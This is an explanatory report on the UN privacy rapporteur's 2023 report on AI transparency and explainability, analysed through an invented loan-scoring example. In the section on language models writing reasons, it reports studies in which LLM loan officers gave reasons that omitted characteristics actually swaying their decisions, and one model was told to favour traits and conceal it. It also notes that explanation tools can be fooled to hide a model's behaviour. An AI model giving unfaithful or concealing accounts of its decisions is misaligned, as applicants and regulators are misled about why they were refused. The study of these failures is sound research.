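# The UN privacy rapporteur's 2023 report on transparency and explainability in AI (A/78/310)

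## What is the report, and what authority does it have?

A/78/310 is a report to the UN General Assembly by Ana Brian Nougrères, the United Nations special rapporteur on the right to privacy, about transparency and explainability in AI systems that process personal data. It is 20 pages long and dated 30 August 2023. Brian Nougrères argues that people should know when an AI system is processing their data, and that people affected by an AI-based decision deserve an explanation they can understand. She wrote the report in Spanish, and the UN issued it in all six of its official languages. The UN's library lists it under her name as *Right to privacy* (2023), a title taken from the Secretary-General's covering note to the Assembly.

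Most of the report's vocabulary comes from data protection law. Suppose a woman applies for a bank loan, and the bank's software uses her income, past debts and address to calculate a credit score. Those details are personal data (information relating to an identifiable person), she is the data subject, and the bank is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. Scoring her is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. A refusal that follows from the score is an automated decision, although laws differ on how much human involvement exempts a decision from their rules. Brian Nougrères cites a Colombian law on such refusals, which requires a lender who turns down an applicant to give the objective reasons in writing on request.

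### The rapporteur and her mandate

A special rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states in Geneva, appoints to examine one subject or one country. According to GAO's *Independent Human Rights Experts*, a 2025 study by the US Congress's audit office, there were 46 mandates on subjects and 14 on countries in November 2024. The Council's president proposes a candidate, with help from a committee of five state representatives, and the Council approves the appointment, which lasts at most six years. Rapporteurs visit countries, write to governments about alleged violations and produce studies. They are not UN staff and draw no salary, though the UN offsets their expenses and its human rights office gives them administrative help. Brian Nougrères therefore writes in a personal capacity, and no government has to agree with a report before she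 submits it.

The privacy rapporteur's mandate grew out of a dispute about surveillance. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, dates the UN's yearly resolutions on digital privacy from Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance in 2013. In March 2015, 92 non-governmental organisations told the UN Human Rights Council in a joint statement (Human Rights Watch, 2015) that a dedicated rapporteur would fill a gap in how people understood the right to privacy, both as a concept and in practice. The Council agreed that month, without a vote, in resolution 28/16, under which Brian Nougrères later submitted her report. That resolution, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (UN Human Rights Council, 2015), discusses intercepted communications and metadata at length but does not mention artificial intelligence. AI came within the mandate through a general instruction to study trends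 and make recommendations on privacy, including on "the challenges arising from new technologies".

The UN Human Rights Council renewed the mandate for three years in 2018 on the same terms. The draft for the next renewal, in 2021, named artificial intelligence, automated decision-making, machine learning and profiling among the technologies with a growing effect on privacy. The Council renewed the mandate a third time on 3 April 2024, again without a vote (UN Human Rights Council, *Mandate of Special Rapporteur on the Right to Privacy*, 2024). UN Geneva (2024) gives the length of this renewal as three years, which extends the mandate to 2027.

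Brian Nougrères, a Uruguayan lawyer, is the second person to hold the post. She advised her country's parliament from 1992 to 2019, and ICEGOV's conference biography, *Ana Brian Nougrères*, describes her as a professor of law, privacy and information technology at the University of Montevideo. The Council appointed her in July 2021 to succeed Joseph Cannataci, and she took up the mandate on 1 August. She was still in office on 11 March 2026, when she presented a report on cross-border data collection to the Council, according to CADE's *UN privacy expert warns of legal gaps in global collection of personal data* (2026). The European Union's statement from that day, *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy* (2026), also addresses her as Special Rapporteur. The six-year limit would end her tenure in the summer of 2027.

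Resolution 28/16 requires the rapporteur to report twice a year, once to the Council in Geneva and once to the General Assembly in New York. A/78/310 is the Assembly report for 2023. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution meant to keep the workload manageable for the Third Committee, its human rights committee. ISHR's *General Assembly reporting cuts to Special Procedures mandates* (2026) examines the reductions in rapporteurs' reporting to the Assembly.

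### Legal force

The report does not legally bind States or companies. When the UN Human Rights Council created the rapporteur's mandate, it called on States to cooperate fully with the rapporteur and to respond promptly to letters about alleged violations, but it asked them only "to consider implementing" the rapporteur's recommendations. Lawyers call reports like this soft law, a term for recommendations, guidelines and declarations that guide conduct without creating obligations.

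Soft law can still matter when it interprets binding law. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the States that have joined it, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy. Because the article is general, a rapporteur can argue for a view of what it requires of a bank's scoring software or a welfare agency's fraud detector, and a court may adopt that view if it finds the argument good. Brian Nougrères makes surprisingly little use of this opportunity. She cites neither article 17 nor its counterpart in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, article 12. She does write that due process and the right to a defence require explanations, but she relies on reasoning and policy documents, and quotes no treaty provision or judgment on either right. A lawyer who wanted to argue that the Covenant already entitles people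 to an explanation would have to build most of that argument without help from the report.

The report has had more effect as a source for other texts. On 17 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/175, *The right to privacy in the digital age*, after negotiations led by Brazil and Germany. A footnote in the resolution lists A/78/310 among ten reports by holders of the privacy mandate. One paragraph of the preamble repeats the 2023 report's summary almost word for word, including its statement that transparency and explainability help people to learn, in a timely and clear manner, how AI uses their information and why. A later paragraph on digital literacy closely follows one of the rapporteur's recommendations.

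The drafters also added users' meaningful consent, "where applicable", alongside the two principles, and left out the next sentence, in which Brian Nougrères ties the principles to due process and a defence against AI-based decisions. The preamble therefore covers informing people but not their use of that information to fight a decision. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so the borrowed wording now has the acquiescence of governments, which a lone expert cannot supply. It is still soft law, because Assembly resolutions on human rights are themselves recommendations.

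### How Brian Nougrères built the report

Its starting point is her own report to the Assembly of the year before, A/77/196, which set out ten principles for handling personal data. They were lawfulness, consent, transparency, purpose, loyalty (usually "fairness" in English-language law), proportionality, minimisation, quality, responsibility and security. To work out what transparency involves, she had compared six international texts:

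- the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR);
- the Council of Europe's data protection convention, known as Convention 108;
- the privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD);
- the privacy framework of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum;
- the data protection standards for the Ibero-American states;
- the privacy principles of the Organization of American States.

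She concluded from these that a controller must tell people, from the moment it collects their data, who is processing it, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and what rights they have. She had already written that people subject to profiling or automated decisions should receive meaningful information about the logic involved, a phrase from the GDPR.

The 2023 report restates these findings in half a dozen paragraphs and then applies them to AI. The main addition is explainability, which was not among the ten principles of 2022 and has its own part, about the reasons behind a decision that affects someone. The report has 64 numbered paragraphs in eight parts: an introduction, AI and personal data, the risks of AI, transparency in general, transparency in AI, explainability, four conclusions, and four recommendations.

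Brian Nougrères mostly quotes and arranges what other bodies had already published. Her definitions of transparency and explainability come largely from the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted in 2021. She takes the division of transparency into traceability, explainability and communication from the 2019 ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel the European Commission set up in 2018. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI provides a test for high-risk uses and a list of minimum information. For practical steps, she uses two 2019 guides from the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, an association of data protection authorities, and a 2020 resolution on accountability by the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide forum of such authorities. She also borrows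 shorter passages from the Spanish data protection agency and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government standards body. The parts on transparency in AI and on explainability end with quotations from national statutes.

The rapporteur presents no investigation, case study or data of her own, and she tests no AI system. She bases her case on agreement among many institutions, on several continents, that had come to ask for much the same things. That agreement is real but narrower than the number of documents suggests. The expert group and the White Paper both came out of the European Commission, and the Spanish agency, which she quotes separately, is also a member of the Ibero-American network. Apart from the GDPR, the laws she cites come from Colombia, Ecuador, Peru, Uruguay and, in Africa, Sao Tome and Principe. She describes her list of transparency laws as non-exhaustive,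 so it would be unfair to read it as a survey, but it doesn't cover legislation in Asia or North America. Agreement among regulators that explanations are desirable is also weak evidence about whether anyone can produce them, and the report offers only a few quotations and no trials on that question.

### The account of risk

The part on risk has five paragraphs and a diagram. Brian Nougrères grants that AI brings society "undeniable benefits and opportunities" and then turns to decisions about people that are biased, opaque or wrong. Her analysis of their causes is a quotation from Alejandro Useche and Jeimy Cano's 2019 study of robo-advisers, programs that give automated investment advice. Useche and Cano locate faults at three stages, and the earlier bank example can illustrate each one.

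The input data may be partial, insufficient, manipulated, outdated or irrelevant. For example, the bank's records may still show a debt that the applicant has repaid. Developers may also introduce faults, either by building a bias into the algorithm's logic, such as a rule that marks down everyone from one district, or by writing a program that runs differently from how it was designed. The output score may be imprecise or have little to do with whether the applicant will repay.

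The scheme suits software whose rules a programmer wrote by hand. It fits machine learning less well because there, according to the White Paper passage that Brian Nougrères quotes elsewhere in the report, the algorithm infers its patterns from data. If a trained model gives a district a low score, the bias may have come from old lending records, in which case the fault in the data is also the fault in the algorithm. The scheme also doesn't show how often things go wrong at each stage, or how badly.

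Brian Nougrères relies on the Commission's White Paper to judge severity. It treats an AI application as high-risk when it meets two conditions. The sector must be one where significant risks are likely, such as health care, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use must also be likely to create such risks, for instance by affecting someone's legal rights or threatening injury. A loan refusal could well meet the condition about use, but it is uncertain whether it meets the one about sector, since banking is not among the White Paper's examples. Brian Nougrères does not comment on this, although lending decisions appear among her own legal examples. The test was also becoming outdated by August 2023. The Commission had proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act in 2021, which she mentions only by citing an opinion on it from the EU's data protection authorities.

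The report does not discuss generative AI, although it appeared nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Brian Nougrères uses a standard textbook's definition of AI, which is broad enough to include chatbots, but the harm she describes is nearly always a decision about a person. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise other problems. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection*, an explainer from August 2024, lists the indiscriminate scraping of personal data for training, the "regurgitation" of that data in answers to strangers, and the difficulty AI companies have in honouring existing data rights. A few passages in the report do apply to these systems. Brian Nougrères quotes the EU's data protection authorities as saying that people should always know when their data are used to train an AI system, and she quotes the expert group's rule that AI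 systems should not present themselves as human. But the report's principle of explainability offers little help to someone whose home address appears in a chatbot's answer, because there is no decision to explain.

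## What must people be told, and can AI systems supply it?

In the report, transparency mostly concerns a system, and explainability concerns a particular decision. A bank can meet most of the transparency demands with a good notice, but whether it can explain a refusal depends partly on the kind of software it uses.

### Transparency

Some duties apply to any controller, whether or not it uses AI. Brian Nougrères lists what it must tell people: its identity, its purposes, its legal basis, their rights, the recipients of the data, the categories of data and, if it got the data from someone else, the source. If a bank learns of a loan applicant's past debts from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records, the applicant needs to know this to send a correction to the right place. The information must be in simple language, with adjustments for children and adolescents.

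AI adds to these duties. Drawing on the European Commission's White Paper, Brian Nougrères says people should be told what a system is for, the conditions under which it should work as intended, and how accurate it is likely to be. They should also know when they are dealing with a machine. The Commission's expert group adds that people should be able to choose a human instead where their fundamental rights require it, and that organisations should disclose why they deployed a system and how much it influences their decisions. For the bank, this would mean telling applicants that software scores them, how often the scores are wrong, and what part a loan officer plays.

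The Spanish data protection agency supplies the most practical passage. It warns that technical detail about an algorithm can confuse people or tire them out, and suggests information that may be relevant instead, depending on the system:

- details of the data behind the decision, including how old they are;
- the relative weight of each item of data in the decision;
- the quality of the training data and the type of model;
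- any profiling, and its implications;
- error or precision figures, on whatever measure the controller uses to validate the results;
- whether a qualified human supervises the system;
- audits and certifications, including the latest audit if the system keeps adapting;
- where the system holds information about identifiable third parties, the ban on processing it without a legal ground and the consequences of doing so.

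The Ibero-American Data Protection Network (RIPD, by its Spanish initials) asks for less. It says a controller should describe the basic workings of the model and how it weights and correlates the data, but need not fully explain or disclose the algorithms. Brian Nougrères quotes this passage from RIPD's *Orientaciones Específicas para el Cumplimiento de los Principios y Derechos* (2019) but omits its last sentence, which says that all this should avoid harming the user's experience. That sentence suggests that the network was thinking more of readable notices than of trade secrets or technical obstacles. She also makes the network's advice stricter. She introduces its measures as ones that "must be taken", but RIPD suggests one of them, keeping people continuously informed about automated decisions, only as good practice.

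The network's exemption makes sense for applicants, since few of them could use source code. But a regulator investigating discrimination might well need the code, and the expert group's guidelines say that explanations should suit the recipient's expertise.

### Explainability

Brian Nougrères argues that people need to know which data and logic led to a decision so that they can judge whether it is correct and defend themselves if it isn't. She treats the explanation as potential evidence of an inaccuracy or injustice. An explanation that leaves someone feeling well treated but unable to spot a mistake would therefore not serve this purpose.

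Brian Nougrères's sources differ on when an explanation is due. UNESCO wants one to accompany any decision whose effects are not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. The Global Privacy Assembly asks organisations to consider giving one on request. The difference matters because people who have no reason to suspect an error are unlikely to ask, but she quotes both positions without choosing between them. The expert group wants decisions to be explainable "to the extent possible", with more explanation where an error would do more harm. In her conclusions, she omits both qualifications and writes that everyone affected by an AI-based decision deserves an explanation that is "clear, simple, complete, truthful and understandable".

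She takes this standard almost unchanged from Nelson Remolina Angarita, a Colombian professor who, according to his university, Uniandes, directs a research group on the internet, electronic commerce, telecommunications and computing. Remolina argues that to explain a decision, a controller must provide the logic or methodology that led to the result, not just report which data went in. He concedes that this is a considerable challenge, but thinks it "achievable if there is a willingness" to explain decisions to people simply.

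The report takes a more technical standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes ("explanation"), and that the intended audience should be able to understand those reasons ("meaningful"). The reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached its output ("explanation accuracy"). The system should also operate only under the conditions its makers designed it for, and only when it is sufficiently confident of its output ("knowledge limits").

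Brian Nougrères paraphrases the last two loosely. For knowledge limits, she asks for a clear statement that the system is not infallible, which a bank could satisfy by printing the same disclaimer on every letter. Under the original principle, the software would withhold a score from an applicant unlike anyone it was built to assess. For explanation accuracy, she calls for a "comprehensive" explanation, whereas Phillips and colleagues accept a simple one for some audiences. They point out that a layperson may have no use for a detailed explanation, even if it is faithful to the system, and that a short one that is easy to follow may leave a lot out. She asks for an explanation that is both simple and complete without addressing this difficulty.

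### A worked example

The following loan refusal is invented. The bank uses a scorecard, which *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes as a linear model that assigns points to each feature, positive or negative. Every applicant starts at 600 and needs 580 to get a loan. This applicant's income adds 40 points, a recorded default subtracts 75, and a short history at her current address subtracts 20:

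600 + 40 − 75 − 20 = 545

The bank refuses her. Unknown to the bank, the default is a mistake, because she repaid that loan on time.

She might learn from a general notice that the bank uses automated scoring to assess credit risk, but not whether the software was right. A list of inputs would be more useful. It would show that the bank considered her income, repayment record and address history, so she could ask to see the data and might find the false default. But she could just as easily spend a month gathering old tenancy agreements, because the list wouldn't show which item led the bank to reject her application.

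A real explanation would give her the points and the cutoff, so she would see that she fell 35 points short and that the default took 75 points off her score. Without the default she would have scored 620, and the bank would have lent to her. Clearing up her address history alone would have raised her score only to 565, and the bank would still have refused her. She would then know what to dispute, and the bank would know which record to check.

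If the default were genuine, the explanation would be just as clear but less useful to her. She might then want to know whether a default should count for 75 points, or whether time at an address helps predict repayment. She couldn't tell from the arithmetic, and would need evidence about the scorecard as a whole, such as the error figures and audits on the Spanish agency's list. The more general disclosures are therefore still needed even when individual decisions are well explained.

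Remolina is right about scorecards. The calculation that produces the decision also explains it, so the bank only has to be willing to send that calculation.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

Many lenders use more complicated models, and the report quotes less hopeful views of those. Brian Nougrères cites the writer Ignacio Gavilán, who sees "profound technical difficulties" in explainability, and the expert group, which warns that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy and vice versa. When she presented the report in October 2023, Syria's delegate raised this trade-off and asked her whether explainability or accuracy was more important. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 21st meeting* (2023), she replied that the two did not conflict and could go hand in hand. The record includes no reasons for her answer.

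For the kind of data in the loan example, the evidence partly supports her. Credit records are tabular, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a model for such data, the explainable boosting machine from Microsoft Research. It calculates a contribution for each feature and adds the contributions together, as a scorecard does, which gives an exact account of each prediction. Its accuracy is comparable to that of random forests and XGBoost, two popular methods that combine many decision trees. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), it had a better average rank than XGBoost across a collection of datasets, but the task was to predict a quantity, whereas a lender usually wants to predict a yes or no.

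Other results are less favourable. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark in which Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 classifiers on several credit datasets. They found consistent gains of 3 to 5 AUC points for ensembles, which combine many simpler models. AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so a gain of 3 to 5 points means ranking three to five more such pairs correctly out of every hundred. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that models that add up separate contributions fall behind on data in which the outcome depends on combinations of many features at once.

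A model that is interpretable in principle can also be too hard to read in practice. Some additive models include a term for each important pair of features, which an analyst can plot as a contour map. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that these maps are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each pair's term to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six tabular benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as the more elaborate pairwise ones.

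A gain in AUC may be worth little to a bank. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) used a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications to train five models and a small neural network that combines them. The combined system beat the best single model by 1.4 AUC points. But of the 1,422 borrowers in the test data who defaulted, it caught only six more than a well-tuned random forest, and it reduced the cost of errors by less than 2%. Random forests are also hard to interpret, so this comparison doesn't measure what a lender would lose by using an explainable model, but it is a reason to doubt that a lender needs the most complex model available.

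The rapporteur's answer to Syria was therefore too strong, though for credit scoring it was closer to the truth than the expert group's warning suggests. On tabular data, choosing an interpretable model lowers AUC by a few points at most, and sometimes not at all, but these results don't carry over to software that judges people from free text or images. The results also change what Remolina's "willingness" must include, because a bank that wants exact explanations must choose its model with that in mind and possibly accept a few more bad loans. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says that reviews of the field fail to separate designing an interpretable model from explaining a black box, a model whose workings people can't read directly. The UN report barely separates them either, and its only hint of the distinction is Gavilán's remark that part of the solution may be to redesign algorithms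 or find new ones.

### Explaining a complex model afterwards

A bank that keeps its black-box model can try to explain each decision after the fact. If the model combines hundreds of decision trees, the bank has no table of points to send to the applicant. Neural networks are even harder to explain. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* (Loredan, 2026) notes that training spreads information across a network through many small adjustments, which makes it impractical to work backwards from one decision. It adds that what the network has learned may not correspond to any concept people use.

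The two most common tools for explaining a model's predictions are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a person's application, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a shared payoff among players. It measures how much the prediction changes when each feature is added to the calculation, and averages this over all the orders in which the features could be added.

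Changing the invented example shows the effect of that averaging. Suppose the bank's new model takes off 75 points for a default alone and 20 for a short address history alone, but 135 for both together. The applicant's score falls to 505. The default lowers the score by 75 points if it is counted first and by 115 if it is counted after the address history. SHAP, using someone with neither mark as the baseline, assigns the default the average, 95. It assigns the address history 40, so the two figures add up to the full 135. But if the bank told the applicant that the default took off 95 points, it would understate what she could gain by correcting it, which is 115 points, for a score of 620.

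A SHAP figure can be correct by its own definition and still not answer the applicant's question. Pratama and Tseng call such figures "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it". They ran SHAP and LIME on their credit system and compared the ten features each rated most important. Eight were the same, but two random selections of ten from the system's 17 features would share about six. The tools agreed only weakly on the order of importance, and the correlation (0.43) was not statistically significant. A bank legally required to state its main reason for a refusal could give a different reason depending on which tool it used. Pratama and Tseng also cite earlier findings that LIME's explanations vary from run to run and that someone who wants to hide what a model does can fool both tools.

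It would often help the applicant more to change the disputed fact and run the model again. This works on a black box as well as on a scorecard, and it shows whether a wrongly recorded default altered the outcome. It doesn't reveal the model's logic, though, so it would meet only part of Remolina's test.

### When a language model writes the reasons

SHAP and LIME produce columns of numbers, which few applicants could use. An increasingly common proposal is to have a large language model turn them into prose. Pratama and Tseng built such a system with phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters. They gave it the four most important factors in a decision, each marked as raising or lowering the risk, and asked for two or three plain sentences. In a case they audited, the text presented three of the four factors as reasons for concern, although the figures showed that they counted in the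 applicant's favour.

One bad letter from a very small model is little evidence of how often this happens. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports results from several language models that wrote up SHAP figures for four datasets, including a German one on credit. Every model reported at least 90% of the applicants' details correctly on every dataset, and the more expensive models made fewer mistakes overall. Errors about whether a factor helped or hurt were most common in the credit data, largely because some facts sound bad but aren't. Having no checking account, for instance, counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini named checking-account status as the top factor regardless of the figures, apparently because one would expect a bank to give it the most weight. Since it was the top factor for fewer women than men, the model's explanations identified the top factor correctly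 for 65% of women and 90% of men.

These are failures of translation, and a bank can catch them by checking each letter against the figures or by using a fixed template. The problem is worse when the language model makes the decision itself, because there may be no reliable figures to check against. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasons seven models gave for their decisions matched what had influenced them. The models, all from 2025, included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They acted as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications and judged job candidates and university applicants.

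The researchers had another language model suggest characteristics that might sway a decision and write two versions of each application that differed in only one characteristic. They then counted how often the decision changed and checked whether the written reasoning cited the characteristic as a factor. They reported a hidden influence only if the effect on decisions was statistically significant and the reasoning cited the characteristic in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

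In the loan task, five of the seven models showed hidden effects of gender, all in favour of women and none larger than 3 percentage points. Signs of good English raised approval rates by 2 to 5 points in three models. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religious affiliation 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. For one pair of otherwise identical applications, its refusal called the debt-to-income ratio a decisive obstacle, while its approval said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio, and either explanation would have seemed reasonable on its own.

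Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by instructing one model to favour certain characteristics and conceal that it was doing so, and detected 85% of these planted biases. But the rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended characteristic, and the automated judge of whether a reason was cited agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. Some of the influences may also be legitimate, since the researchers use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or not. The test could also miss biases, because it counted a characteristic as cited even when the reasoning dismissed it. A model that called an applicant's ethnicity irrelevant but was still influenced by it would have passed.

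A bank could willingly give an applicant everything such a model wrote about her application and still unintentionally mislead her. She could not discover this from her own case. An effect of 3.7 percentage points can be detected only by running thousands of paired applications, which a bank or a regulator can do but an individual applicant cannot.

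## What does it ask of States and companies, and how did governments respond?

An applicant who can't detect bias from her own case depends on a regulator or the bank to look for it. Brian Nougrères addresses her formal recommendations only to States. Her demands on companies appear in the conclusions and in passages she quotes from other bodies.

### The four recommendations

The rapporteur urges States to promote transparency in AI, write the principle of explainability into their laws, promote ethical practices in AI projects that process personal data, and support digital literacy. These four recommendations total just over 120 words, so a government carrying them out would have to settle most of the details itself.

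The recommendation on explainability is the most definite, because a government whose laws lack the principle must change them to comply. But lawmakers would have to decide whether the law covers a loan refusal that an officer signs after looking at the software's score, or only one that the software issues alone. They would also have to decide when the bank must give reasons, what those reasons must contain, and who checks them. Brian Nougrères quotes policy documents and national laws but doesn't tell States which of them to follow.

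The rapporteur wants the law to give people both an understanding of the decision and "the tools to defend their human rights". It is unclear whether she regards the explanation as the tool or wants States to add others. This matters to the loan applicant whose file wrongly records a default. The bank's figures would show her what went wrong, but she would still need someone with the power to correct the record and reconsider the loan. If the law required the bank only to explain its decision, correction and reconsideration would depend on the bank's goodwill or on other laws.

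A government could easily claim to have promoted transparency by making companies publish their error rates, setting up a public register of the systems its own agencies use, or merely holding a conference. Brian Nougrères doesn't separate the State's role as a regulator of AI from its role as a user, although a welfare ministry could disclose how its own fraud-detection software works without waiting for a new law on companies.

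The recommendation on ethical practices also aims for transparency and explainability, and adds only softer ways of pursuing them, such as codes of conduct or conditions on research grants. A government drafting a code could use the Ibero-American network's 2019 advice to developers, which Brian Nougrères quotes. The advice includes assessing the effects on privacy, building in privacy and security from the design stage, checking data quality and using anonymisation tools.

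The rapporteur wants citizens to have enough digital literacy to understand AI, transparency and explainability and to demand their rights. A government would probably have to change school curricula and find ways to reach adults, but she sets no target for judging the results. Education would be most useful where the law provides explanations only on request, since people need to know that explanations exist before they can ask for them.

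### What she says to companies

Brian Nougrères concludes that AI developers must be transparent about how they collect, store and use data, how AI-based decisions are made, how reliable those decisions are and how secure the information is. "Must" is stronger than "urges", but she presents this as a conclusion rather than a recommendation and doesn't specifically ask States to enforce it.

She also doesn't say to whom developers owe this transparency. Suppose the bank bought its scoring software from another company. The vendor knows which data it used to train the model and how often the model erred in testing, but it has no dealings with the applicant. The bank decides on the loan and may know little about the model. The rapporteur puts duties on controllers (here, the bank) in her general account of transparency and on developers in her conclusion, but she never says that the vendor must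 give the bank the information it needs to explain the decision.

Surprisingly for a privacy expert, the rapporteur also concludes that transparency and explainability demand "publicity of the decisions" made with AI, as well as of the logic behind them. Read literally, this would require a bank to publish its loan refusals. She presumably means that the bank should publish its method and tell each applicant their own result, but the text doesn't make that distinction.

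The Global Privacy Assembly's 2020 resolution, which Brian Nougrères quotes twice, gives organisations more detailed guidance. Before using an AI system, they should assess its potential effects on human rights, test its reliability, accuracy and security, and look for bias in both the system and its data. They should disclose that they use AI, what data it uses and the logic involved. They should also name an accountable person who can hear concerns about automated decisions and trigger a review. Anyone who asks should get an explanation in clear language and have a human intervene in the decision.

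These measures would help the applicant more than a right to an explanation alone. Testing before launch might catch a bias she could never see, and she could report the false default to the named person. The measures also apply to organisations that use AI, so the bank couldn't leave everything to its vendor. But the privacy authorities only urged organisations to consider them, and Brian Nougrères doesn't include them in her recommendations to States.

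### What the recommendations leave out

The recommendations set no deadlines and include no way to monitor whether States follow them. Brian Nougrères doesn't ask States to punish a company that refuses to explain a decision or gives false reasons, and she names no use of AI that they should ban. She also offers no rule for handling two objections likely to come up often. A company may argue that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, and a public agency may argue that it would endanger security, for example by teaching fraudsters how to avoid detection.

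Some of this is normal for a rapporteur, who can't impose penalties and is writing for countries with very different legal systems. But UN officials had already shown that they could be more specific. In a September 2021 report to the Human Rights Council on AI and privacy (A/HRC/48/31), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights recommended that States ban AI applications that cannot comply with international human rights law, such as social scoring by governments and systems that sort people into groups on discriminatory grounds. The High Commissioner also recommended that States suspend the sale and use of high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist. Remote biometric recognition in public spaces, which includes live facial recognition, was to be under a moratorium at least until the authorities could show that it met privacy standards and had no significant problems with accuracy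 or discrimination.

In the 2021 recommendations, the High Commissioner also wanted independent authorities to enforce data privacy laws and States to stop intellectual property rights from blocking meaningful scrutiny of systems that affect human rights. Security agencies get no general exemption. Law enforcement, national security and finance are among the sectors the High Commissioner would regulate first, and any interference with privacy must be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

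In her 2021 report, the High Commissioner also recognised that some machine-learning systems find patterns that are difficult or impossible to explain, and advised States to avoid systems that could seriously affect human rights if nobody can meaningfully audit them. Brian Nougrères gives no such advice. Under her principle, a ministry that can't explain its software's decisions has failed the people affected, but she doesn't say whether it must stop using the software. Neither report sets a timetable or is binding. Oddly, she doesn't cite the 2021 report, though it covers much of the same ground and would have filled several of these gaps.

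Brian Nougrères and the High Commissioner take similar positions on explainability, and both asked for more than governments were willing to support. The High Commissioner wanted States to require "adequate explainability" for all AI-supported decisions that can significantly affect human rights. Governments used the phrase in the UN Human Rights Council's resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023), which they adopted without a vote on 14 July 2023, less than seven weeks before the date of Brian Nougrères's report. But they stressed only the need to pay attention to "promoting" adequate explainability, according to the level of risk, and didn't define "adequate".

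The same governments acknowledged that certain applications of AI pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, but didn't call for a ban on any. *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023), an assessment by the civil-society group Global Partners Digital, criticises this as a weakened version of what the High Commissioner had sought, though it welcomes the resolution overall. Brian Nougrères's call for explainability in law therefore went further than what the Council had just agreed to, even if her recommendation looks modest compared with the one from 2021.

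### The debate in the Third Committee

Brian Nougrères presented the report to the Third Committee on 13 October 2023. According to the United Nations summary record, the meeting lasted an hour and three-quarters and also covered reports on the extractive industries and modern slavery. The European Union and eight States responded to her. None rejected her recommendations or promised to put explainability into law. Only the EU, Malaysia and Syria mentioned explainability by name in their recorded statements.

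The EU and Austria asked the most relevant questions. The EU asked which regulatory tool would best make AI comply with human rights, and what the UN could do to promote transparency and explainability. Austria said users should know when an organisation uses AI, for what purposes (including training), and how it makes decisions. It asked what protection people have against automated processing and how they can opt out. It also raised automated weapons, which the report doesn't cover.

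Brazil called for human oversight, transparency about data processing and decisions, and international standards to protect sensitive personal information. Luxembourg focused on children, who need information in simple language to make sensible choices, and asked how to help young people understand the risks of AI. Malaysia welcomed the recommendations but warned that privacy protection must not hold back research and innovation, especially in developing countries. It asked what the greatest obstacle to making transparency part of AI governance was.

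Much of the rest of the discussion concerned spying. The United States spoke about commercial spyware, which had recently turned up on the phone of a prominent independent Russian journalist, and urged other governments to restrict such tools as it had. Its recorded statement doesn't mention AI. Russia called for regulation and ethical standards for AI, then accused Western countries of blanket surveillance and of obstructing technology transfer. China described its personal information law and its provisional rules on generative AI, then devoted about half of its statement to accusing the United States of cybertheft and of searching its own citizens' data without warrants. The UN's press account, *Third Committee Underscores Need for Legally Binding Tool*, gives these exchanges even more prominence. Its opening overview names only these three of the governments that responded to Brian Nougrères,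 and reports only what they said about surveillance and technology transfer.

In her reply, the rapporteur said that AI carries inherent risks and that States should reduce them without cutting innovation short. This addressed Malaysia's concern, but she didn't say what should happen when a safeguard does slow innovation. She distinguished formal education, which introduces privacy at different stages of schooling, from awareness-raising for the general public. She said people of all ages need to understand the risks of giving others unrestricted access to their data.

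She also said that the first step was national rules for each domain, and that where specific rules didn't exist, protection should rest on general principles such as purpose and proportionality. Purpose means that a controller uses data only for its stated aims, and proportionality means that it uses the data no more than those aims justify. Both principles could restrain a bank that wanted to search an applicant's social media, but they wouldn't clearly entitle the applicant to the reasons for a refusal. That is a good argument for the explainability law Brian Nougrères had recommended, though the record doesn't show her making it. The record also doesn't contain an answer to Austria's question about opting out.

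### Later use

The day before the debate, governments on the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 54/21, *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023). They encouraged businesses to promote the transparency and "adequate explainability" of algorithmic decisions, including those made by systems that keep a human involved. They didn't cite A/78/310, so the similar wording shows that explainability was already familiar in UN negotiations and isn't evidence that the rapporteur had persuaded anyone.

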